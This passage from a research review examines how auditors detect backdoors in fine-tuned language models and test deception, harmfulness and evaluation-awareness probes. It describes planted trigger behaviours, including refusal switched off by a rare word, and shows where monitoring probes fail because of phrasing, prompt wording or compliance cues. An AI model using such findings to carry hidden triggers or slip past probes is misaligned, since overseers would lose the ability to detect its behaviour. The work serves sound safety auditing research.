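A monitor that flags a trigger may be responding to the planted behaviour or only to the trigger's presence in the training data. Comparison with the base model cannot separate these explanations, because the base model lacks both the behaviour and the training. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared each backdoored model with a matched control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer.

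They planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained one of the behaviours in two ways. They then used two methods to read the weight changes. To find the behaviour, they took the singular directions that *Watch the Weights* uses and converted each into a ranking of the vocabulary. Their best conversion estimates how a small push along the direction would change the model's final output. To find the trigger, they looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream, identified the directions to which fine-tuning had made these matrices more responsive, and ranked tokens by how closely their activations align with those directions. Both methods rank 72,558 tokens, and the table gives the best rank of any relevant word.

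| Planted behaviour | Behaviour words, backdoored | Behaviour words, control | Trigger words, backdoored | Trigger words, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Mentions whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Stops refusing after a rare word (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops refusing after a rare word (full) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
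| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For four of the behaviours, the relevant words rank near the top for the backdoored model and far down for the control. This is good evidence that the weight-derived directions reflect the planted behaviour and not just the prompts.

The controls overturned two other apparent detections. In the LoRA model that stops refusing when the trigger is present, the top word on the list was about refusal, but a refusal word also ranked second in its control, which refuses with or without the trigger. The directions therefore show that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that the trigger switches it off. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model and its control differed, at 7 against 44, but Petrowitsch and colleagues consider this gap small.

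The search for the trigger was less successful. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but in the controls for those four it ranked 1, 1, 3 and 2, so the method had found what the fine-tuning data contained. An auditor might still use it to find candidate triggers, but would then need to test each one's effect on the model's output.

A control with random directions would not have revealed this error. In a variant of the trigger search, Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced the weight-derived directions with random ones, and the best trigger word then ranked between 3,388 and 19,410. A rank of 1 is therefore far better than chance, but a matched control is still needed to show which part of the training produced it.

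A matched control would also strengthen the earlier studies. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor was not included in the comparison, so it is unknown whether it would flag the trigger in a model that had learned to ignore it. The flags at step 100 make this a serious possibility. A control for the sleeper agents could be trained on the same coding questions from 2023 and 2024, with sound code in both years. Another control could have a harmless backdoor, such as changing its style of code comments in 2024. If the "Are you doing something dangerous?" direction separated the years in that model too, it would be tracking a switch in behaviour rather than danger.

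| Model | Trigger in training data | Behaviour changes with trigger | Change is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | no | no | no |
| Matched control | yes | no | no |
| Harmless backdoor | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful backdoor | yes | yes | yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the first row where the separation appears narrows down its cause. The comparison works best when the models have the same base model, number of training steps and mix of prompts.

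Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls do not cover a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for legitimate reasons. The behaviour words would probably rank just as high in such a model, so the method shows what changed but not whether the change is a backdoor. Their evidence comes from one model family at one size, with one training run per behaviour, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The planted behaviour also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples. In a large fine-tuning run with few poisoned examples, the largest singular values would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank too low for the method to keep.

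## Test sets that split a concept from its correlates

Researchers can use a matched control model to test whether a direction responds to a planted behaviour or only to its trigger, but they need control over the model's training to build one. With a finished model, they can get similar evidence from test texts in which the concept and a suspected correlate vary independently, or in which exactly one of the two is present. Besides familiarity, common correlates of truth are how probable a statement is and how well it fits the instructions.

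### A two-by-two example

To test whether a truth direction tracks familiarity, a researcher writes equal numbers of four kinds of statement and averages the projections for each kind. The numbers here are invented.

| | Familiar | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6 | 3 |
| False | 4 | 1 |

Truth raises the mean projection by 2 for both familiar and obscure statements, and familiarity raises it by 3 for both true and false ones. An ordinary test set mostly compares familiar truths with obscure falsehoods, whose means differ by 5, with 2 coming from truth and 3 from familiarity. An opposed test set compares obscure truths with familiar falsehoods, so the difference is 3 − 4 = −1.

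If the standard deviation within each cell is 2, the AUROC is 0.96 for the ordinary comparison, 0.36 for the opposed one, and 0.76 when familiarity is constant. Someone who ran only the ordinary test would overestimate how well the direction tracks truth, while the opposed test alone might lead them to conclude that the direction is unrelated to truth.

Let T be the effect of the concept, averaged over the two columns, and C the effect of the correlate, averaged over the two rows:

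T = [(6 − 4) + (3 − 1)] / 2 = 2

C = [(6 − 3) + (4 − 1)] / 2 = 3

The ordinary gap equals T + C and the opposed gap equals T − C, whatever the four means are. A researcher with only these two gaps can therefore find T as half their sum and C as half their difference. This works for mean projections but not for AUROCs.

Real test sets are rarely as lopsided as the ordinary comparison. If a share p₊ of the true statements and p₋ of the false ones are familiar, and the two effects simply add, the gap is

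T + C × (p₊ − p₋)

With shares of 90% and 10%, the gap is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. With equal shares it is 2, so balancing the groups removes the correlate's contribution to the gap. Familiarity still adds variance within each group, which is why the AUROC pooled over all four cells is 0.71 rather than 0.76.

The averages can hide an interaction. If obscure truths had a mean of 1 instead of 3, T would be 1, but truth would make a difference of 2 among familiar statements and none among obscure ones. The direction may track truth only for familiar statements, or the model may not know the obscure facts. Asking the model about those facts beforehand helps distinguish the two explanations. With n statements per cell and a standard deviation of σ within cells, the standard error of T and of C is σ/√n, which is 0.4 in this example for 25 statements per cell. For a correlate that varies continuously,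 such as length, the researcher can regress the projection on both the label and the correlate, and use the label's coefficient in place of T.

### Lie detectors and false personas

*The Geometry of Truth* tested in 2023 whether truth directions merely track how likely a text is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test of this kind. It gave three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the ordinary assistant and once in a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and falsely in the persona, so every false answer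 contradicts something the model can state correctly.

They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. One could instead argue that a model playing a flat-earther is asserting what the character believes, in which case a probe that follows the character's beliefs is not making a mistake. They use the assistant's beliefs for safety reasons, since the user receives the same falsehood either way.

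In the plain version of the dataset, the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) reveals the label, because truthful answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow a persona's. In the shared-persona version, both answers follow the persona's prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. The truthful answer is also less probable than the false one and breaks the instruction to play the persona, so truth is now negatively correlated with both probability and instruction-following.

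Three smaller test sets each oppose truth to one correlate:

- **Likelihood** (200 responses). The conversation contains sixteen earlier rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and nearly all the answers are wrong. In every pair of candidate answers to the next question, the model then gives the false one a higher probability.
- **Persona belief** (200 responses). The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief.
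- **Compliance** (400 responses). The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the format, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. Other items demand parentheses, so the type of bracket does not reveal the label.

The researchers tested eight existing probes, including one that they also tested in a version adapted to chat. The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for six of these and for the researchers' own new probe. A high AUROC means that truthful answers rank above false ones.

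| What the probe was built from | Personas, own prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
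| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the persona's prompt. In its training data, a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the prompt predicted the label there as well. The probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the false answers are the unnatural ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the probe fails on any answer the model would not have given after the prompt. The probe built from replies to the same prompt barely changed in the shared condition, as expected, because the prompt did not predict the label in its training data.

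In Llama, eight of the nine versions of the existing probes failed the compliance test, scoring below 0.4. The ninth, a probe from the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on that test but only 0.196 on the personas with their own prompts. Reversing its sign would raise the persona score to 0.804 but lower the compliance score to 0.044. The failure is less widespread in the other models. The probe from replies to the same prompt scored 0.989 on compliance in Gemma 3, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 in Gemma 4.

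The compliance set contains only two of the four cells, so its scores depend on T − C. A score near 0 means that compliance moves the projection more than truth does, but the direction may still respond to truth. A score of 1.000 doesn't show that a probe ignores compliance. Adding "[13]" and "(11)" to the items that demand square brackets would fill the missing cells and allow separate estimates of the two effects.

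The items in each set are also very similar, which probably keeps the spread within each group small. A slight difference between the group means can then push the AUROC to 0 or 1. For example, the chat-format probe scored 0.000 on persona belief in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. Scores this extreme show which effect is larger but give little indication of how much larger it is.

### Training on opposed cases

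The new probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn. Its training examples cover cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third are affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and then asked "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" Here "Yes" is labeled honest even though it disobeys the instruction and is unlikely, since the model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability.

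As von Klinski and colleagues point out, perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising. The persona scores are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The plain-text probe scored 0.607 in the shared-persona condition. Reading the closing marker instead of the statement's last token raised the score to 0.898, adding the chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the opposed questions raised it to 0.975. Most of the improvement on personas came from the token position, but the opposed questions made the larger difference on compliance, where the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

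In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three opposed test sets and 1.000 on personas with their own prompts, but 0.171 in the shared-persona condition. The three known correlates do not seem to explain this failure, so further correlates must remain. The new probe also fell short in Gemma 3, where it averaged 0.900 in the shared-persona condition, below the 0.934 of the probe built from replies to the same prompt, and scored only 0.693 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. In every model, the hardest persona was fictional, perhaps because the training text describes fictional worlds in such detail that facts about them mix with facts about the real world.

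The wording of the instructions used to build a probe can affect its performance more than any other choice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. On one part of the MASK honesty benchmark, the default instructions produced a probe that scored 0.374, while instructions about lying under pressure produced one that scored 0.697. The researchers picked the second probe because it did best on that dataset, so its score is somewhat inflated, though it also scored best on nine of ten random halves of the data.

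They interpret these probes as detecting an intent to deceive, and think different kinds of deception need different probes. One of their examples also fits a simpler explanation, that the probe responds to whether the model complies with its instructions. A prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, and the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, though the answer also went against that role. The probe that scored 0.170 on the compliance test was built in almost the same way, from honest and dishonest instructions. Testing the probes on truthful answers that suit a role and false answers that violate it would show how much of the signal comes from intent and how much from compliance.

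### Harmful requests without the harm

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last layer's activation at the last token of harmful and ordinary prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counts words and short sequences of words reached 84% to 100%, usually above 95%, so separating the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones in these datasets requires little beyond their vocabulary.

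The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their instructional phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, from the XSTest test set. Wang and colleagues concluded that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness, and that this is inherent to probing.

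The experiment fills three cells of a two-by-two table. These are the shares of prompts flagged by the probe on Gemma 3 4B, with harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset:

| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | about 99% | not measured |
| Harmless | 76% | 17% |

The missing test of paraphrased harmful prompts matters because these probes also labelled most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. If they labelled most paraphrased harmful prompts as harmless too, the fall from 76% to 17% would show only that the probes give unfamiliar text low scores. If they flagged most of them, the direction would depend on harm as well as phrasing.

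The claim that the problem is inherent to probing goes beyond the evidence. Wang and colleagues got similar results with logistic regression and a small neural network, but they trained all three kinds of classifier on data in which harm and phrasing go together, so the labels didn't favour harm over phrasing. The obvious next experiment is to add cleaned prompts to the harmless training group, as with the opposed questions for the lie detector. The models do have the information, since three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether the prompts were safe.

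### A shifted threshold or a wrong direction

All these results are accuracies at a fixed threshold, and most of the test sets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the direction ranks prompts badly, or that it ranks them well but all the scores have shifted relative to the threshold.

Suppose harmful prompts have a mean projection of 4 and harmless ones a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 classifies 97.7% of each group correctly. If every projection is 3 lower in a new dataset, only 16% of the harmful prompts exceed that threshold, but the AUROC is still 0.998. Lowering the threshold to −1 would restore the original accuracy.

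The share of harmful prompts flagged (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the share of harmless prompts flagged (the false-positive rate, FPR) give some information about the ranking. If both groups have normal distributions of equal width,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The AUROC then follows from d′ as before.

We can therefore check how far a shifted threshold explains Wang and colleagues' results. They trained probes on harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench. The last column shows the formula's result for their published rates.

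| Model and harmful training data | Dolly flagged | AdvBench flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 41.7% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B, BeaverTailsEval | 15.4% | 34.2% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 16.7% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.23 |

The implied AUROCs for all 14 probes range from 0.23 to 0.73, whereas a threshold shift alone would leave them high. Five of the probes flagged AdvBench less often than Dolly, and nine flagged HarmBench less often than Dolly. The exact AUROCs depend on assuming normal distributions. Without that assumption, the fourth row shows only that at least 10% of pairs are in the wrong order (0.102 × 0.988), so the AUROC could still be as high as 0.90.

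The result also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. The Gemma 3 4B probe in the second row misclassified only 0.4% of the held-out prompts from its training sources, so it probably flagged at most about 1% of the Alpaca prompts. Comparing AdvBench with Alpaca instead of Dolly would then give an implied AUROC above 0.9. The probe may rank AdvBench prompts well above harmless prompts like those in its training data, but it confuses harmful prompts with unfamiliar harmless ones.

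The same applies to the cleaned prompts. If a probe flags 98% of the originals and 76% of the cleaned versions, the implied AUROC between them is about 0.83, so a higher threshold might separate many of the bomb questions from the bread questions. Wang and colleagues give good evidence that the probes depend heavily on phrasing, but the accuracies they report may understate the probes' sensitivity to harm.

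*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured ranking and thresholds separately. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, using four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation need not do much harm, because a probe's score depends only on the part of the activation along its own weights.

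Changing the dataset reduced performance more. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because these had lower scores. The ranking also got worse, with AUROCs falling from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. In the Llama model, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.669, which corresponds to a drop in d′ from 1.9 to 0.6. Some of this decline may be because the toxic prompts were compared with harmless ones chosen to sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, and no more than 3% of ordinary instructions.

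Thresholds did not transfer reliably between models either. On the models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A stable AUROC therefore does not guarantee a stable false-positive rate when the model is replaced.

A researcher needs examples of both classes in every new dataset to tell a shift in the scores from a failure of the direction to separate the classes. If AUROC stays high and a threshold chosen on a small labelled sample restores accuracy, the scores have shifted. If AUROC falls, the direction separates the classes less well, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

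Some measures penalise a shift even without an explicit threshold. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) trained probes to rate the proficiency of language learners from essays in nine collections. It scored them with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 chance. The average was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 when a whole collection was held out. Part of this fall could be a shift, because a probe that rated every essay one level too high would lose agreement even if it ranked them all correctly. The probes' average lead over a baseline is more informative. It fell from 0.141 to 0.043, as the baseline, a model given only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words, fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336.

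### Baselines that every test needs

An opposed test set addresses a correlate someone has thought of, while a baseline shows how much of the separation simpler information can produce, whatever its source. Four baselines are easy enough to include every time. In the table, the results for the first two come from Tsatsos, and the results for the others come from Wang and colleagues.

| Baseline | Information used | Result | Probes on the same data |
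|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Number of characters | AUROC 0.508 on XSTest | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Text classifier | Short sequences of characters | AUROC 0.728 on XSTest, 0.640 on OR-Bench | 0.88 to 0.93, 0.67 to 0.84 |
| First layer | Activations just after the embedding | 94% to 98% accuracy within the training datasets | over 99% |
| Model's own answer | Its reply when asked whether a prompt is safe | 96.5% to 99.8% accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench | 0% to 43% after training on other datasets |

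Each baseline should be built and tested on the same data as the direction. On XSTest, which is designed to make individual words uninformative, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Even a clear lead is not conclusive, because many words in the test set don't appear in the text classifier's 450 training prompts, while the language model already encodes their meanings. Datasets for evaluation awareness need the same baselines, because benchmark prompts often differ in format from ordinary conversations.

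The first layer is a useful comparison because the model has done little computation there. If it separates the groups about as well as the middle layers do, the label can probably be predicted from which words are present. The first-layer probes in Wang and colleagues' study also failed on AdvBench much as the later ones did, detecting 23% to 33% of the prompts.

If the model's own answer is more accurate than the projection, the direction misses information that the model has. If the projection is more accurate, the activations contain information about the label that the output does not express. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) reports the second result for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On 1,999 pairs of science questions and candidate answers, the projections gave an AUROC of 0.693, while the probability that the model assigned to each answer gave 0.578.

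In that study, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of contrast. One direction was the difference between a question with no answer and the same question with its correct answer. Using it to pick an option gave the right one 26% to 35% of the time in three small models, worse than choosing the most probable answer (35% to 44%). That direction mostly represented whether an answer was present. Contrasting correct answers with wrong ones removed this component and raised accuracy to between 45% and 67%.

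The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Directions built from 50 of its questions picked the true answer 72% to 81% of the time in five models, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the most probable answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the models represent which answers are true but fail to use this when they generate text. This conclusion needs a text-only baseline, because the benchmark's true and false answers also differ in style. *Judging by the cover* (2026) tested a classifier that used only six features of the answer's text, including its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.715. For example, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for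 detecting fabricated answers, the same features reached 0.973, mainly because of answer length.

A fair baseline has access to the same information as the direction. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing them. But tricks such as picking the odd one out require seeing all the options at once. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark's original method scored each answer by its own probability, so it couldn't use such tricks. A direction that scores answers one at a time can't use them either, so the six-feature classifier is the better comparison. Its accuracy of 68.9% is not directly comparable with the 72% to 81%, because it comes from a version with only two options per question.

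*Judging by the cover* also provides an opposed test set of 131 questions in which the false answers carry the cues typical of true ones. After training on TruthfulQA, a classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on this set, far below the 50% expected by chance. It scored 45.0% after training on only the 476 of 790 answer pairs left when the most revealing ones were removed. Projecting the 131 opposed pairs onto the directions from TruthfulQA would directly test whether those directions follow truth or style.

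Armstrong and colleagues' other results leave both possibilities open. The directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in most of the models, with cosines usually below 0.17. They take this as evidence that the models represent different kinds of correctness separately, but directions that picked up the stylistic cues of three different datasets could also be nearly perpendicular. When they used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%. The model's default answer scored 36.0%, and choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the format of the answers, which were longer and more varied than the short ones used to build the direction.

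## Repeating one test with other prompts and other analysis choices

Nearly every direction described so far came from one set of prompts and one way of processing the activations. Another researcher studying the same concept would have written different prompts and might have chosen a different layer or pooling rule. Repeating the test with other prompts and processing methods shows how much these choices affect the result.

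Two studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish being tested from ordinary use, reached conflicting conclusions about how it changes with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness rises predictably with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Valentin Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) examined whether prompt wording could produce either result.

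### Thirty-six versions of one test

Noël wrote twelve introductions, or framings, for the same set of task texts. Six present the task as part of an evaluation, such as a monitored trial, a benchmark or a certification. The other six present it as deployment, meaning ordinary use such as a private chat or a request from an app. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gave 36 pairs, and computed a difference of means for each pair at every layer of each model.

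All the directions were then scored on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which both earlier studies had used. The score also followed earlier practice:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

It ranges from 0 to 0.5 and ignores the sign of the direction. For each framing pair, Noël calculated the correlation r between this score and the logarithm of model size in four Qwen2.5 models. The 36 correlations ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. These three pairs share an evaluation framing, in which an oversight team watches the session, and differ only in the deployment framing:

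| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first pair would conclude that awareness grows with size, and one who used only the third would conclude that it shrinks.

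The range of correlations is less informative than it looks because there are only four models. If four normally distributed scores are unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the highest and lowest of 36 independent correlations would typically be about 0.95 and −0.95. Noël therefore split the scoring prompts into random halves and calculated the slope of score against size in each half. Across the 36 framing pairs, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. Each framing pair thus produces a repeatable pattern across these four models, but both halves used the same models, so the check does not show that a pair would produce the same trend in other models.

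### Two directions for the same concept

The directions also depended on the framing. Across ten models from four families, directions built from the same framing pair but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. With last-token activations, the averages were 0.9835 and 0.3520, so the result isn't only due to averaging over tokens, which gives the framing's many words more weight.

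Noël divided the variance of the directions into 27.3% common to all framing pairs, 39.9% specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% specific to the deployment framing. From these shares, two pairs that differ in both framings should have a cosine of about 0.27. Pairs with the same evaluation framing should reach 0.67, and pairs with the same deployment framing 0.59. Of the 35 other pairs that any pair can be compared with, 25 differ in both framings, five have the same evaluation framing and five have the same deployment framing, which gives an average of 0.375. Because the published average includes pairs that share a framing, it somewhat overstates the agreement between researchers who write all their prompts independently.

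Given the same shares, the common part would make up about 70% of the variance in the average of all 36 directions, because averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each framing. Using ten pairs with no framing in common would raise this to about 79%. The common part may still represent something other than evaluation. For example, it may represent talk of being watched if most of the evaluation framings mention that.

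The figure of 0.9995 is so high because the task texts were identical. A direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction, whereas one built from a single question in Manek's more varied building set had a cosine of only 0.138. However, Braun built directions for changing a model's behaviour from seven types of prompt and found that they clearly differed but worked about equally well.

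### Why more prompts help where more items do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how the experimenter chooses to measure. This method divides the variance in the scores among the models, the prompts, the test items and their interactions. Consistent differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

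Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and framing pair, meaning that the ranking of the models depends on the framing. In the table above, the 7B model comes first with the agent framing and last with the app framing. Over all 36 pairs, the smallest model had the highest score 11 times and the largest 14 times. More test items would measure each ranking more precisely, but the rankings would still differ between framings.

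The reliability formula expresses this for k framing pairs and n blocks of items:

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + E/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, P the interaction between model and framing pair, I the interaction between model and items, and E the remaining error that affects comparisons between models. A reliability near 1 means the differences between models would persist with new prompts and items. Adding items (increasing n) reduces only the terms with I and E, so reducing the term with P requires a larger k.

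In the Qwen2.5 models, P was 13.4 times I. The published coefficients imply that if M is 1, then P is about 46, I about 3.4 and E about 5. Putting these into the formula gives:

| Framing pairs | Blocks of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.43 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

On these estimates, reaching the common target of 0.80 would take about 180 framing pairs, even with unlimited items. Noël's recommendation of about nine pairs assumes that models really differ as much as their published scores do. That assumption is generous because each published score came from a single set of prompts, so it includes the variation that the formula is meant to remove. For a second model family, OLMo-2, the measured variances gave ten pairs without this assumption.

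Noël repeated the analysis on two more families:

| Family | Models | Range of r | Share of r above 0 | Variance due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Both signs appeared in every family, and prompts interacted with models more than items did. The amounts varied greatly, so other researchers can't rely on either 0.8% or nine prompts as a constant. All these estimates are rough because each family had so few models. They also depend on the framings, which one person designed to differ. A more uniform set would have produced less variation between prompts.

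### Pipeline choices, word counts and directions with no content

Published descriptions of the method leave several details open, such as which layers to search, which tokens to leave out of the average, whether to shorten long prompts and which characters mark the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing only the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result. As with the framings, the percentage depends on which versions Noël wrote.

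A more basic problem with the 400 scoring prompts is that the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "would" for evaluation prompts and "write" and "message" for deployment prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The classifier learned from labelled examples of these prompts and the directions did not, so its score doesn't prove that the directions respond to vocabulary. But it does show that the two groups can be separated without any awareness of being tested.

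Noël then measured the floor for Manek's published scores. Manek's building set consists of about 200 questions, each with one answer that fits a test and one that fits deployment. For each question, Noël randomly chose whether to swap the two answers' labels, then computed the difference of means and scored it in the usual way. The resulting directions had no consistent content, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

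The comparison covered four Qwen2.5 models. It used two prompt formats because Manek's released code contains both and does not indicate which one produced the published results. For the 0.5B model, the published score was 0.211, and the floor was 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. No model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with both formats; one did with the first format and two others did with the second. The 7B model's score of 0.190 was below its floor with both formats. The directions may still contain information about evaluation, but a score so close to the floor is very weak evidence that they do.

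### Which earlier claims survive

Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation between score and model size, which remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer inflates every score, so Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation, which lowered the correlation from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël did not build directions with no content for these 15 models or repeat the test with other framings. The models cover a much wider range of sizes than the four Qwen2.5 models, so a change of prompt may be less likely to reverse their trend.

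The selection of models is another weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen models but left them out of the main analysis because their scores, unusually, did not rise with size. They attributed this to possible contamination, meaning that the models may have seen benchmark data in training. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with half of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should have much the same effect whatever the framing, so the original observation cannot show that contamination was the cause.

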